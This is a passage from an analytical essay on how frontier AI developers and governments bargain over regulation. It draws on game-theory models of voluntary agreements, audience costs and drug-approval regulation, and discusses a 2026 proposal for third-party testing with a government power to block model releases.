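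A single company may volunteer for the opposite reason, to encourage regulation. DuPont was the world's leading producer of CFCs, the refrigerants that damage the ozone layer, and was ahead in developing substitutes. In 1988 it offered to stop making CFCs by 1999. Two years later governments tightened the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on ozone, from a 50 percent cut to a complete phase-out. Lyon argues that DuPont had shown regulators that the goal was affordable, and then gained most from a rule that hurt its competitors more. An AI company with a large safety team could likewise volunteer for expensive tests in the hope that a law will require them of everyone.

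Maxwell and colleagues assume that firms can't reverse their voluntary pollution cuts, for example because they have built cleaner equipment. A developer can rewrite a published safety policy much more easily, so its promise will prevent a law only if people expect the developer to keep it, perhaps because breaking it would carry an audience cost.

### The case for informal threats

Legal scholars mostly dislike regulation by threat. Wu's *Agency Threats* (2011) defends it for industries where the technology or business model is new and the facts are still changing. An agency that makes a formal rule too early may write a mistake into law, while a warning is easy to revise. Wu finds informal methods much harder to justify in a mature industry. Frontier AI seems to fit this defence at present, since a rule written for one generation of models could be out of date when the next one arrives.

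Brito (2014) objects on rule-of-law grounds. He writes that agencies often choose informal documents to avoid executive review and other checks, and that the threats Wu defends are completely unenforceable. Courts offer limited help because the Administrative Procedure Act generally lets them review only an agency's final action, and a warning rarely counts as one. US courts try to separate unlawful coercion from permissible persuasion, but Álvarez Ugarte (2026), in *Ruling by bullying*, finds that they struggle to enforce the distinction. He suggests making routine contacts between regulators and companies more transparent, to reduce abuse while still allowing regulators to use informal pressure.

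That seems a sensible condition to attach to Wu's argument. Uncertainty about a technology is a good reason to delay a permanent rule, but not to hide what officials have asked for in the meantime. Secrecy also makes it hard to tell when the uncertainty has passed and the informal arrangement should end.

### Formal models of AI regulation

Most recent game theory research on AI developers examines how companies respond to an existing rule, which helps with only part of the bargaining problem. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, modeled a developer that builds a general-purpose model and a second company that adapts it for a particular use, such as medicine. A regulator announces minimum safety levels for one or both companies. The companies then agree on how to divide the revenue, and each decides how much to invest.

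In the simplest version, safety is the product's only attribute, customers pay more for a safer product, and each extra unit of safety costs more than the last. In an example where all the cost and revenue parameters equal 1 and the two companies split the revenue equally, the developer brings safety to 0.25 without regulation, the application company raises it to 0.5, and each earns 0.1875.

Now suppose the regulator requires only the application company to reach 0.49. The developer can stop investing in safety, because the application company still does slightly better by meeting the minimum alone than by leaving the market. Safety falls from 0.5 to 0.49, and the developer's profit rises to 0.245, while the application company is left with about 0.005. Laufer and colleagues proved that, in this version of the game, whenever both companies get a share of the revenue, some weak minimum imposed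 only on the application company will backfire.

Rules for both companies can have the opposite effect. With a minimum of 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the application company, safety doubles and each company earns 0.25. Both wanted to invest more, but neither could trust the other to do its part, and the rule ensures that both do. This gives companies a commercial reason to ask for regulation.

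The result matters for bargaining because a threat of regulation works only if the developer would lose from the rule. A developer that expects to profit from a weak rule aimed at its customers won't make concessions to avoid it. It also won't make concessions to avoid a well-designed rule that benefits everyone, and may lobby for that rule instead.

*A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) examines laws that reward openness, such as the EU's AI Act, which exempts open-source models from some documentation duties. In the paper's formal model, a regulator sets a threshold for what counts as open and a penalty for AI models that fall short. The developer chooses how open to be, giving up sales revenue in return for a better reputation and lower hosting costs. Another company then decides how much to improve the developer's AI model.

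The developer may respond in one of three ways. It may open the model just enough to meet the threshold. If the penalty is too small for the openness required, it keeps the model closed and pays the penalty, which leaves both companies worse off and the model no more open. If the threshold and penalty are both too high, it withdraws the model from the market. The regulator needs to set larger penalties for better models, since their developers have more revenue to protect.

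Qiu and colleagues mostly treat openness as a benefit and acknowledge that they leave out safety risks. Their policy advice doesn't carry over directly to disputes about release, where the government usually wants less access. The possibility of withdrawal still applies, because a developer won't accept terms that are worse for it than leaving the market, however likely the threatened rule is.

In both models the regulator fixes the rule in advance, and the companies bargain only with each other. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) lists the strategic interaction between AI firms, users and regulators among the questions that still need study. For now, the account of developers bargaining with governments rests mainly on theory and evidence from pollution.

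### The objection that these deals are weak regulation

Critics can say that a government settles for a voluntary deal because it can't get a law, and that the public is less protected as a result. The arithmetic partly supports them, since at a probability of 0.4 the developer never accepts terms worth more than 40 to the regulator, while the rule would have been worth 60. Glachant (2004), in *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement*, likewise found that a voluntary agreement never reaches the best outcome for society.

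But the regulator in the example can choose only between a deal and a 40 percent chance of the rule. That chance is worth 24 to the regulator, while the midpoint deal is worth 32. Glachant similarly finds that when the polluter can lobby the legislature, the agreement gives a more efficient level of pollution control than the legislation.

The defence fails if the prospect of a deal makes the law less likely. President Clinton's administration proposed energy taxes in early 1993 but dropped them by June after strong political resistance. Later that year it offered subsidies and voluntary programmes. Lyon says that such US government programmes tend to appear where there is no serious threat of regulation, and that industries fight a proposed law harder when they expect a voluntary programme to replace it. Suppose this extra lobbying cuts the probability of the law passing from 0.4 to 0.2.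 The midpoint deal is then worth 16, and the regulator would have done better to rule out any deal from the start and keep its expected gain of 24.

Weak enforcement can have the same effect. If the developer carries out only 60 percent of terms nominally worth 32, the regulator gets about 19. J. Clarence Davies, who took part in a review of US pollution programmes, said in Resources' *Voluntary Incentives Are No Shortcut to Pollution Abatement* that it is difficult to create strong incentives for industry without changing the law. The exception, in his team's assessment, was trading in sulphur dioxide permits, which was backed by a statute.

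The objection therefore holds for only some deals. A regulator that could check compliance and had a credible alternative to a deal probably got more by bargaining than it would have by waiting. A regulator with neither may have got little beyond a public announcement. In early December 2026, the three bills in Congress were a fairly distant threat to US developers. The executive branch was probably the more credible source of pressure, because it can send an export letter in an afternoon.

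### What would count against this view

If this view is right, terms should become stricter as a binding rule becomes more likely and looser as it becomes less likely. If Congress abandoned its licensing bills and the courts ruled out export letters for hosted models, but developers still gave agencies the same access, the developers would have to have another reason for cooperating, such as wanting the government's business or its help in finding flaws.

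If this view is right, developers should also turn down terms that are clearly worse for them than the rule they fear. This is hard to test because outsiders cannot observe how likely developers think the rule is, and almost any deal looks reasonable if one assumes a high enough probability afterwards. A fair test has to estimate the threat from evidence that existed before the deal, such as vote counts, draft orders or the company's own warnings to investors.

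Cameron's theory implies that refusing a demand sometimes wins concessions. If developers that refuse regularly get the same demand again, or a harsher one, then refusal isn't winning concessions in this field, and companies should learn to settle early. A successful industry promise to regulate itself should reduce the pressure for a law. If campaigners and legislators push just as hard after companies make their promises, the companies have accepted restraints without getting what they wanted.

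## The view that public commitments change what each side can do

A developer that has avoided a law by promising restraint may later find the promise inconvenient. A public promise is more believable because other people can punish the developer for breaking it. Either side can also ask the public to put pressure on the other. These two uses of publicity are easy to confuse because a single speech can do both.

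### Asking the public for help

The political scientist Samuel Kernell used the term "going public" for a president's direct appeals to ordinary voters in a fight with Congress, and contrasted it with bargaining. As MIT OpenCourseWare's *Introduction to the American Political Process* (2020) summarizes his argument, the president rarely offers legislators anything in exchange, so they face a penalty for refusing but get no reward for agreeing. Compromise also becomes harder once voters know the president's position. Kernell linked the rise of the tactic to better communications and transport, more personal campaigns and a larger federal government.

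Jo and Rothenberg describe going public as a way for the president to bypass legislators while still bargaining with them, presumably to make them more willing to agree. Similarly, a developer could ask its users to complain to Congress about an agency that has blocked its model, and the agency could describe the model's dangers on television while talks continue.

An appeal of this kind changes the other side's fallback. In the earlier licensing example, if an agency's campaign raised the probability of the rule from 0.4 to 0.6, the highest cost the developer would accept would rise from 40 to 60, regardless of what the agency itself had promised.

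Past disputes are weak evidence of how well such appeals work, because the side that is already losing has the most reason to make one.

### Making one's own retreat expensive

The idea of tying one's own hands comes mainly from the economist Thomas Schelling. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, traces it to a 1956 article on bargaining. A buyer gets a better price if the seller believes she has made her highest offer, but the seller knows that buyers bluff. She can make her offer believable by making it impossible or very expensive to pay more. Schelling applied the same reasoning to nuclear threats, which were hard to believe because carrying them out would have been suicidal.

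Public statements can make it harder for a leader to back down because of audience costs, the losses an actor suffers with voters, customers, staff or investors when it breaks a public commitment. Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, modeled a crisis in which each leader repeatedly chooses whether to attack, back down or escalate. A leader loses more by backing down the longer the public confrontation has lasted, and the leader with the stronger domestic audience is less likely to back down. In the model, once the crisis has begun, the publicly known military strength of the two countries has no direct effect on which leader backs down.

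In the licensing example, with the probability back at 0.4, any terms from 24 to 40 suit both sides. Suppose the developer's chief executive announces that the company will never accept terms costing more than 28. Suppose also that going back on this would cost the company another 15. Terms of 32 would now cost it 47, which is worse than the 40 it expects to lose if the talks fail. It will therefore accept no more than 28, and the regulator has to settle for terms between 24 and 28. If going back on the announcement cost only 5, the company would still accept terms of up to 35.

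If the regulator has also publicly promised voters terms worth at least 36, and would lose 15 by accepting less, no terms satisfy both sides. The talks fail even though anything from 24 to 40 would have suited both before the announcements. In Fearon's theory, war can similarly follow when both leaders commit themselves publicly before they learn how determined the other is.

### When a promise binds

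Suppose a developer has promised not to release a model until an outside laboratory finishes testing it. A rival is about to launch, so releasing early would gain the developer 30. There is a 0.6 probability that the people who care about the promise would notice the breach. If the audience cost is *A*, the developer expects to lose 0.6 × *A* by breaking its promise. It keeps the promise only if that expected loss exceeds 30, so *A* must be greater than 50.

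| Gain from breaking the promise | Probability that the audience notices | Audience cost must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.6 | 16.7 |
| 30 | 0.9 | 33.3 |
| 30 | 0.6 | 50 |
| 30 | 0.3 | 100 |
| 60 | 0.6 | 100 |

A developer may sincerely make a promise when breaking it would gain little, and the audience cost is then enough to deter it from doing so. If competition raises the gain above the audience cost, the promise no longer binds, even though the audience cares about it as much as before.

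The chance of being noticed depends on who has the information and whether others believe them. In *Politicians, the Media, and Domestic Audience Costs*, Slantchev (2006) modeled two ways for citizens to learn whether a leader's policy is good. They can listen to the leader and the opposition, who both have political reasons to mislead, or to news media that may be inaccurate or biased. An AI developer's rivals and critics are in much the same position as the opposition, because outsiders may discount a competitor's accusation even when it is true.

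Vague wording also weakens a promise. If the developer promised only "appropriate" testing, people may know exactly what it did and still disagree about whether it broke the promise.

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes tying hands from sinking costs, which means paying in advance. A government that mobilizes troops spends the money whether or not it later fights. Similarly, a developer might spend 20 on a testing laboratory before making any promise. The money is already spent when the rival prepares to launch, so breaking the promise still gains 30 and the audience cost must still exceed 50. The spending may persuade outsiders that the developer cares about testing, but only if a developer that didn't care wouldn't have been willing to spend 20 to appear to care.

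### Who can punish a broken promise

Voters matter most in the research on international crises, but they can't remove the head of an AI company, and other people can hurt a developer more directly.

| Audience | What it can do to a developer | What it can do to a government |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Resign, refuse work, report a breach to the press or officials | Resign, leak documents, testify to lawmakers |
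| Customers | Cancel contracts or move to a rival | Complain to lawmakers when an order cuts off their service |
| Investors | Refuse new money or press for new management | Lobby, or fund political opponents |
| Voters | Support stricter laws | Remove elected officials |
| Other officials | Investigate, withhold contracts, propose a binding rule | Hold hearings, cut budgets, overrule an agency |

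Staff are the most likely to notice a breach, since they know which tests the company ran. But those who own shares benefit from an early launch, so they may have mixed feelings about exposing a breach. Customers may welcome one because they get a better model sooner.

The audience cost is the developer's net loss from these reactions. If the developer would lose 60 from staff leaving and gain 20 from grateful customers, the audience cost is 40, and the promise in the example doesn't bind.

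### Bargaining in front of an audience

In Cameron's account of presidential vetoes, bargaining fails because Congress doesn't know what the president will sign. *The Politics of Blame* (Groseclose and McCarty, 2000) showed that it can also fail when the two sides know everything about each other but voters don't know the president's preferences. In the paper's model, Congress sends the president a bill, which he signs or vetoes, and voters try to work out his preferences from the bill and his response. He wants to look moderate, while Congress wants him to look extreme. Congress therefore sometimes writes a bill that it knows he will veto, even though both sides would prefer an available compromise to the existing law.

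Suppose an agency and a developer both know that, compared with no agreement, a 20-day test would be worth 10 to the agency and 5 to the developer. The agency could demand 90 days instead, knowing that the developer will refuse. The public can't judge how long such a test should take, so the refusal makes the developer look reckless. If that impression is worth 15 to the agency, perhaps because it helps win a bigger budget, the agency demands 90 days and nobody tests the model.

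Neither side wanted an untested model. The developer could also cause that outcome by offering a test so short that the agency would have to reject it and look hostile to new technology.

Groseclose and McCarty tested one implication of their model on data from 1956 to 1992. The president's approval fell by about two percentage points after a veto of a major bill, roughly twice the effect of a one-point drop in GDP. This supports the idea that a veto can hurt a president, which gives Congress a reason to provoke one, but it is weaker evidence that Congress does so deliberately.

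The tactic should work less well when the audience can recognize an unreasonable demand. Independent experts who explain publicly how long a competent test takes could therefore make a deal more likely, even if they tell the two negotiators nothing new.

### The dispute over whether audience costs exist

Past crises are a poor guide to the size of audience costs. If leaders expect the public to punish an empty threat, they will avoid making one, so nobody will see the punishment. *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (Tomz, 2007) avoids this problem by using survey experiments, including one on a representative sample of 1,127 US adults.

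Participants all read about a country that invaded its neighbor. Half read that the US president stayed out, and the others read that he threatened to use force but did nothing. The invasion succeeded in both versions. Disapproval of the president was 33 percent when he stayed out and 49 percent when he made the empty threat. This difference of 16 points (95 percent interval, 10 to 22) is the audience cost, meaning the added disapproval for making a threat and not carrying it out.

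This reaction can influence leaders only if they expect it. Tomz (2009), in *The Foundations of Domestic Audience Costs*, reports a similar experiment with 47 members of the British Parliament. Of those who read about a prime minister making an empty threat, 59 percent thought most voters would disapprove, compared with 15 percent of those who read about one who stayed out. The sample was small, and the interval for the difference runs from 19 to 66 percentage points, but even 19 points is substantial.

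In *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, Trager and Vavreck (2011) compared backing down with the other ways a crisis could end, including war. They found that audience costs can become so large that a president would sometimes rather fight a war he won't win than back down. The equivalent for a regulator or a developer would be continuing a losing fight over a model because backing down would look worse.

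Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, looked for this mechanism in crises since 1945 and found hardly any sign of it. Leaders usually keep their threats vague so that they can retreat. The public cares more about the policy than about whether the leader kept his word, and it cares about national honor whether or not he made a threat. Snyder and Borghard also doubt that authoritarian opponents understand audience costs in the way the theory requires.

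The best evidence for the theory would be a case in which the public opposed military action but still punished its leader for threatening it and not following through. Snyder and Borghard found no clear case of this. In the Suez crisis of 1956, which they consider the clearest example of an ultimatum, the leader who backed down escaped punishment. In Britain's 1898 dispute with France over Fashoda, the prime minister seemed to commit himself by publishing his diplomatic letters, but the public had already demanded firmness.

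They think Tomz's surveys exaggerate audience costs by drawing attention to the broken threat, which news coverage may not do. They also cite experiments by Levendusky and Horowitz in which the audience cost was much smaller when the president could point to new information that justified backing down. In the testing example, an audience cost of 70 would make the developer keep its promise, but if a plausible excuse halves that cost to 35, it is too small to do so.

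Reiter goes further and argues that states avoid tying their hands at all, so that they can stay out of the wrong war. Developers have a similar reason to leave exceptions in their safety policies, since nobody can be sure what the next model will do or which tests will still make sense.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. Tomz shows that people dislike empty threats they know about, while Snyder and Borghard show that leaders usually avoid the full penalty. A clear promise that is easy to check is therefore much more credible than a general statement of principle.

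Tomz's result is also hard to apply to AI because he studied leaders who threatened to act and then didn't, whereas a developer that promises not to release a model breaks its promise by releasing it. *Commitment and Consistency in Audience Costs Theory* (Levy et al., 2015) found that the public also punishes leaders who promise to stay out of a conflict and then enter it, though less than leaders who make empty threats. But a 2021 replication, *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?*, found a penalty only for empty threats. The experimental evidence is therefore weakest for promises not to act, which matter most in a developer's safety policy.

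Staff may be an exception. They remember the promise without a reminder from a survey or a newspaper, and some may have joined the company because of it. None of these experiments measured how employees react, so this is a guess.

### Tests for developers and governments

If public promises bind developers, developers should be more likely to keep promises that are clear and that outsiders can check than promises that are vague or that only staff can observe. A fair test needs cases in which a developer had something to gain from breaking a promise, since keeping it is otherwise no evidence either way. The view would be much less plausible if developers broke clear, checkable promises as readily as vague ones.

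A closer equivalent to Tomz's experiment would compare two developers that release similarly risky models, one after promising not to and one without having made any promise. If the developer that broke its promise loses no more staff, customers or investors than the other, these groups are reacting to the release rather than to the broken promise.

The theory predicts that government officials will give up a public demand less readily than a private one. The theory would be wrong if officials regularly accepted much less than they had publicly demanded and lost no support, budget or authority. Cases in which an official cites new test results need to be judged separately, because a good excuse can prevent the penalty even when the audience cares about broken commitments.

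Groseclose and McCarty's model also implies that publicity can make a dispute harder to settle even when the facts and the legal position stay the same. A researcher could test this by following a single dispute and checking whether offers that both sides were considering disappear after it reaches the news. If the talks continue on the same terms, the audience has made little difference. Comparing public disputes with private ones would be misleading, since the hardest disputes are the most likely to become public.

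## The view that disputes turn on evidence about safety

When an official drops a public demand and cites new test results, the results may be the real reason or only an excuse. A developer and a regulator can disagree about a release because neither knows whether the model is safe and one needs to be surer than the other before taking the risk. More testing could then resolve the disagreement without either side forcing the other to give in. Economists have studied this kind of disagreement mostly for new medicines, where a company pays for the trials and an agency judges the results.

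### How sure each side needs to be

In an example with invented figures, a regulator gains 10 when a safe model is released and loses 90 when an unsafe one is. If the model is safe with probability *p*, the regulator expects 10*p* − 90(1 − *p*) from a release. This is zero when *p* is 0.9, so the regulator wants to be at least 90 percent sure the model is safe. The developer also gains 10 from a safe release but loses only 15 from an unsafe one, because most of the harm falls on other people. It is willing to release the model when it is 60 percent sure the model is safe.

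Between 60 and 90 percent, the developer wants to launch and the regulator wants to stop the launch, even if they agree on every fact about the model. Outside that range, they agree on whether to launch.

Suppose the developer and the regulator both start out 70 percent sure that a model is safe. They run a test that 95 percent of safe models and 30 percent of unsafe ones pass. Out of 1,000 models like this one, 700 would be safe and 665 of those would pass, along with 90 of the 300 unsafe ones. So 665 of the 755 models that pass, or about 88 percent, would be safe.

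| Results so far | Confidence that the model is safe | Developer's expected gain from release | Regulator's expected gain from release |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 2.5 | −20 |
| One pass | 88% | 7.0 | −1.9 |
| Two independent passes | 96% | 9.0 | 5.9 |
| One pass, then one failure | 35% | −6.4 | −55.5 |

After the model passes the first test, the developer is more eager to launch, but the regulator is still just short of agreeing, so the dispute continues. A second test would settle it, because a pass would persuade the regulator and a failure would put the estimate at 35 percent, where even the developer would hold the model back.

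This works only if the second test is independent of the first. If it uses the same method and would always give the same answer, passing it leaves confidence at 88 percent. The two sides may also start with different levels of confidence. A regulator that starts at 40 percent is only 87 percent sure after two passes and needs a third.

Liability, meaning a legal duty to pay for harm, narrows the range of disagreement by making an unsafe release more expensive for the developer.

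| Developer's loss from an unsafe release | Confidence the developer needs | Range of disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 60% | 60% to 90% |
| 40 | 80% | 80% to 90% |
| 90 | 90% | None |
| 190 | 95% | 90% to 95%, where only the regulator wants a release |

The effect of liability depends on the damages the developer expects to pay. A claim for 75 that succeeds one time in three adds only 25 to its expected loss, which raises its required confidence to 80 percent. A company also can't pay more than it owns, so liability does little to deter it from risking a disaster that would cause damages many times greater than its assets.

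### What developers choose to submit

In the example, both sides see the same evidence, but a real developer usually knows more about its product than the agency does, and it chooses when to apply. *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* (Carpenter and Ting, 2007) models a firm with a private early estimate of its product's quality. The firm can submit the product, give up, or run a test whose result everybody sees. After two tests, it must submit or give up. The regulator has a higher standard than the firm and can only accept or reject the product.

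Firms with good private information and a good first result tend to submit earliest, while weaker ones test again or withdraw. The regulator's veto deters the worst products, so the products firms submit are better on average than those they develop. But the regulator can't screen out products that fall just short of its standard, because their makers find it worthwhile to apply alongside makers of better ones. In the model, a regulator that knew what the firm knew and could run its own experiments would make none of these mistakes. This is a fairly strong argument for giving a government its own testers as well as a veto.

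The cost of testing affects when the regulator approves bad products. When tests are expensive, a firm with a mediocre product is tempted to apply after one good result instead of paying for another test. The regulator expects this and rejects more early applications, so it approves fewer bad products at that stage. After a long series of expensive tests, it reasons that only a confident firm would have kept going, so it approves more readily and lets through more bad products. Large firms can usually test more cheaply, so the model predicts that bad approvals after short testing will come more often from large firms, and those after long testing more often from small ones.

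Carpenter and Ting tested this on new drugs approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), using two measures of a mistaken approval, and found consistent support. The data are observational, and because they cover only approved drugs, they can't show how many good drugs the FDA rejected. If the result carries over to AI, an early application from a rich laboratory deserves some suspicion, whatever the laboratory's reputation.

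### When to stop testing

*Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) models a firm that decides how long to keep testing a product. Results arrive continuously, and the firm and the regulator both see them and adjust their confidence in the product. If confidence reaches an upper limit, the regulator approves. If it falls to a lower limit, the firm gives up, because further tests would cost more than they are likely to earn. Raising the upper limit also raises the lower one, since a firm that needs more favorable evidence to win approval gives up sooner. A stricter standard therefore keeps out more bad products, but it also leads firms to abandon some good ones after unlucky early results.

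They then compared three ways of dividing control. In the first, the firm makes a single request, which the regulator must accept or refuse for good. In the second, the regulator can keep asking for more tests. In the third, the regulator announces a standard before testing begins and sticks to it. US drug regulation moved roughly in that order. Early in the twentieth century, companies showed doctors whatever evidence they had. A 1938 law, passed after a toxic medicine killed about 106 people, led to the FDA's power to demand more evidence. After the thalidomide disaster, amendments in 1962 let the agency set standards for trials in advance.

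The earlier example shows why an announced standard helps. Suppose each test costs the developer 3 and one failure ends the application. The regulator pays nothing for tests, so it would like to see four passes. The developer would then expect to spend about 9 on testing for a release worth 5.7 to it on average, so it never starts testing. If the regulator promises to accept two passes, the developer expects to spend 5.3 for a release worth 5.9 on average, and it goes ahead. The regulator's expected gain is then 3.9 instead of zero.

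Developers have to believe that the regulator will keep to the standard it announced. Once the model has passed two tests, the developer would rather pay for two more than abandon it, so the regulator is tempted to ask for them. A developer that foresees this does not seek approval. Henry and Ottaviani prove that a standard announced in advance is at least as good for both sides as open-ended review.

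If testing is free and delay does no harm, the announced standard is best, because testing continues until everyone knows the truth. If testing is expensive enough or delay harmful enough, the single request does better for the two sides combined. The regulator ignores the firm's testing costs and profits, so it tends to set the standard too high.

This finding supports letting a developer choose when to apply for approval, but not launching over the regulator's objection, because the regulator keeps its veto in all three arrangements and approval is permanent. The analysis also counts the firm's profits as part of the public good, which people worried about catastrophic harm may not accept.

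### Approval, withdrawal and liability

*Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018; published in *Management Science* in 2022) added a second period, after launch, in which people learn from using the product and someone may withdraw it. The best plan for society then sets three levels of confidence in the product: a low one for abandoning it before launch, a high one for launching it, and one in between for withdrawing it after launch. In this model, an unregulated firm would launch at once and never withdraw the product.

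Who should decide whether to launch or withdraw a product depends on how much of its benefit goes to people other than the firm. If the firm captures all the benefit, making it pay for all the harm aligns its incentives with society's, and it can decide for itself. When a little of the benefit goes to others, it is best for an agency to control launch and withdrawal and for the firm to bear some liability, which discourages it from pursuing unpromising products. When a lot goes to others, as with a vaccine in a pandemic, liability makes the firm abandon good products too early. The agency should then decide alone, apply lenient standards and shield the firm from lawsuits.

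Liability and a power of withdrawal also affect the launch differently, even if they would remove the product at the same moment. Liability takes money from the firm while the product is on the market, so the firm has less reason to pay for testing. Under a power of withdrawal, the firm keeps its revenue until the product is ordered off the market. If tests are cheap, the firm spends longer preparing for launch so that the order comes later.

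An AI developer could use this analysis to ask for lenient approval and little liability, since its models may benefit many people who never pay for them. But leniency at launch makes sense only if the agency can withdraw the product later, and it can't withdraw a model whose weights have been published. Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, studied activities that are expensive to undo and whose effects can be learned only after they begin. They found conditions under which a regulator should promise never to reopen its decision.

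A regulator that can act only after launch may also discourage firms from looking for harms. *Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2026) models a firm that divides a fixed budget between building a product and investigating its dangers. The regulator can fine the firm only with proof of harm. If the expected harm is modest, the regulator leaves an uninvestigated product alone, so discovering a danger only exposes the firm to a fine. If the expected harm is large, the regulator tries to ban products whose harm is unknown and imposes the maximum fine when it knows the harm. A firm that investigates may avoid the ban, but the fine takes its whole profit. In both cases, the firm does better to spend its whole budget on the product.

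Figueroa and colleagues conclude that a government that wants firms to investigate must accept some worse decisions later, for example by limiting fines for very harmful products. Otherwise, whoever can investigate at the lowest cost should do so. Their analysis mainly concerns products that nobody can easily change, such as asbestos. A developer can often add a filter to an AI model on its own servers, so it has more reason to look for faults than the firm in their analysis.

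### What carries over from drug approval

Commentators had been proposing an "FDA for AI" since at least 2023, often without saying what they meant. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) gave an early and careful definition. Under approval regulation, a firm must run tests before it may take a further step, and the regulator uses the results to decide whether to allow it. The tests and the veto strengthen each other. A firm tests more thoroughly when its launch depends on the results, and the regulator can insist on good methods because it needs the results to decide.

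Some of this applies to frontier AI. Drug companies behave well with the FDA partly because most of their profit will come from products the agency hasn't approved yet, and AI developers likewise depend on their next model. Carpenter and Ezell also suspect that approval works best in industries with a manageable number of firms, a condition frontier AI meets for now.

Other conditions are harder to meet. A drug is a particular molecule, but a developer may change a model's filters and instructions every week, so the regulator has to decide which changes need a new approval. Drug reviewers know most of what can go wrong, such as liver damage, and have statistics for measuring it, whereas Carpenter and Ezell see deep uncertainty about what the harms of AI are. AI may also harm people who never used it, and the company that builds a model may not be the one that adapts or runs it. Carpenter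 and Ezell stop short of rejecting the idea, and suggest that governments learn from other kinds of AI regulation while testing methods improve.

*Certified Safe* (August 2024), which cites Carpenter and Ezell, is more favourable. It calls for serious consideration of approval regulation and sets out steps for a government to take first. It also notes that the FDA has already approved more than 800 medical devices that use AI. Those devices have a stated medical purpose, which makes them much easier to test than a general-purpose model. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) draws lessons from the agency but does not treat it as a model to follow. In July 2024 the institute thought that any enforcement before launch was a distant prospect.

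### The argument over a power to block

In his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published on 10 June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that qualified third parties test every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The tests would cover the risks of cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could worsen the other three. The government could block or reverse a release if the tests revealed unacceptable risks. The testers might work for a government agency or for private organisations that the government licenses and inspects. Alongside the essay, Anthropic published a legislative proposal, which The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes as aimed mainly at the US federal government.

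Amodei's argument is partly about timing. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, nobody knew what form the dangers would take, so a detailed law might have imposed useless paperwork and missed the real risks. Anthropic therefore supported laws that made developers disclose their safety procedures. He thinks the abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model have since made the danger concrete enough to justify binding rules, and he compares frontier models to aircraft, which need certification before they carry passengers.

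The confidence example gives another reason to let regulators block releases. A developer can disclose that it is 70 percent sure its model is safe and still want to launch. Liability could deter the launch, except where the harm would exceed what the company could pay, and in those cases a regulator could block it.

Opponents doubt that officials would use the power well. After the disputes over Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, wrote that nobody knew what had made the models too dangerous or what would make them safe enough. It argued that the June executive order may in practice have created an FDA for AI, with most of the usual faults. The complaint is mainly about secret standards, and a law could require officials to publish them. Amodei himself wants to limit the power to his four areas and guard against political favouritism.

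A published standard, however, is only as good as the tests behind it. If 60 percent of unsafe models pass instead of 30 percent, two passes raise confidence from 70 to only 85 percent, and the developer needs a third pass. With still weaker tests, the agency must either block nearly every model or approve models without good evidence that they are safe. Carpenter and Ezell's doubts about measuring harm are therefore more damaging to the proposal than Cato's complaint about secrecy.

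Critics also worry about delay, and Amodei's essay partly supports them. He complains that drugs typically take seven to eight years to get through the regulators and urges agencies to avoid excessive scepticism about medicines that AI helps to design. His answer is that AI's dangers are growing faster than governments are responding. That may justify creating an agency, but it doesn't explain why its staff would be quicker than the FDA's. Malladi (2020), in *Judged in Hindsight*, shows why they might not be. A regulator may limit or delay approval, even when it isn't waiting for new information, if others will later judge it with knowledge it lacked at the time.

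Critics also suspect self-interest. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules to lock in its dominance. Carpenter and Ting's model gives that suspicion some support, because the regulator's wrongful rejections after short testing fall mostly on smaller firms. A threshold based on computing power would exempt many small developers, but not a new company trying to build a frontier model.

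The comparison with aircraft also implies less government testing than it first seems to. Henry and colleagues describe US aircraft certification as lenient and backed by a serious threat of liability. Since 2005 the Federal Aviation Administration has delegated many tests to the industry, and it authorised the Boeing 737 MAX after less than two years of testing. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019. Anyone who wants to copy the system for AI has to decide how much testing to leave to developers and whether to copy the liability too.

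### What real disputes should look like

If disputes turn on evidence about safety, the developer and the agency should settle sooner when both can see the full results of the same tests than when each relies on its own tests. A fair comparison needs models of similar risk, because officials may ask for more tests in the hardest cases. It should also allow for results that narrow a disagreement without ending it, as the first pass did in the example.

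If a dispute turns on evidence about safety, the agency should also change its position soon after new results arrive, and in the direction they support. If it lifts a restriction when only a court date or the developer's public standing has changed, the dispute probably wasn't about the evidence. If strong results arrive and the agency still waits, Malladi's explanation fits better than the idea that the agency is seeking information.

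If this view is right, developers should pay for more testing when an agency publishes its standard in advance than when it can keep adding demands, and they should launch more cautiously where courts can award large damages. If neither published standards nor liability makes any difference, their launch decisions depend on something else, perhaps a rival's schedule.

If the view is right, an agency will make the same decision about two models with the same test results and similar safeguards, whichever company built them and however well that company gets on with the government. The clearest evidence against the view would be an agency treating equally risky models differently.

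## The view that no settled division of authority exists

An agency may treat two equally risky models differently because it favours one company, or because it has no agreed rule to apply. The accounts so far all assume some rules. Howell's game has a fixed order of moves, and Segerson and Miceli's regulator and firm know what happens if their talks fail. Critics of US practice in 2026 argue that developers could not rely on any such rules. They doubt that anyone knew who held which power, who was making the decisions or how to get a decision overturned.

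### What the critics found missing

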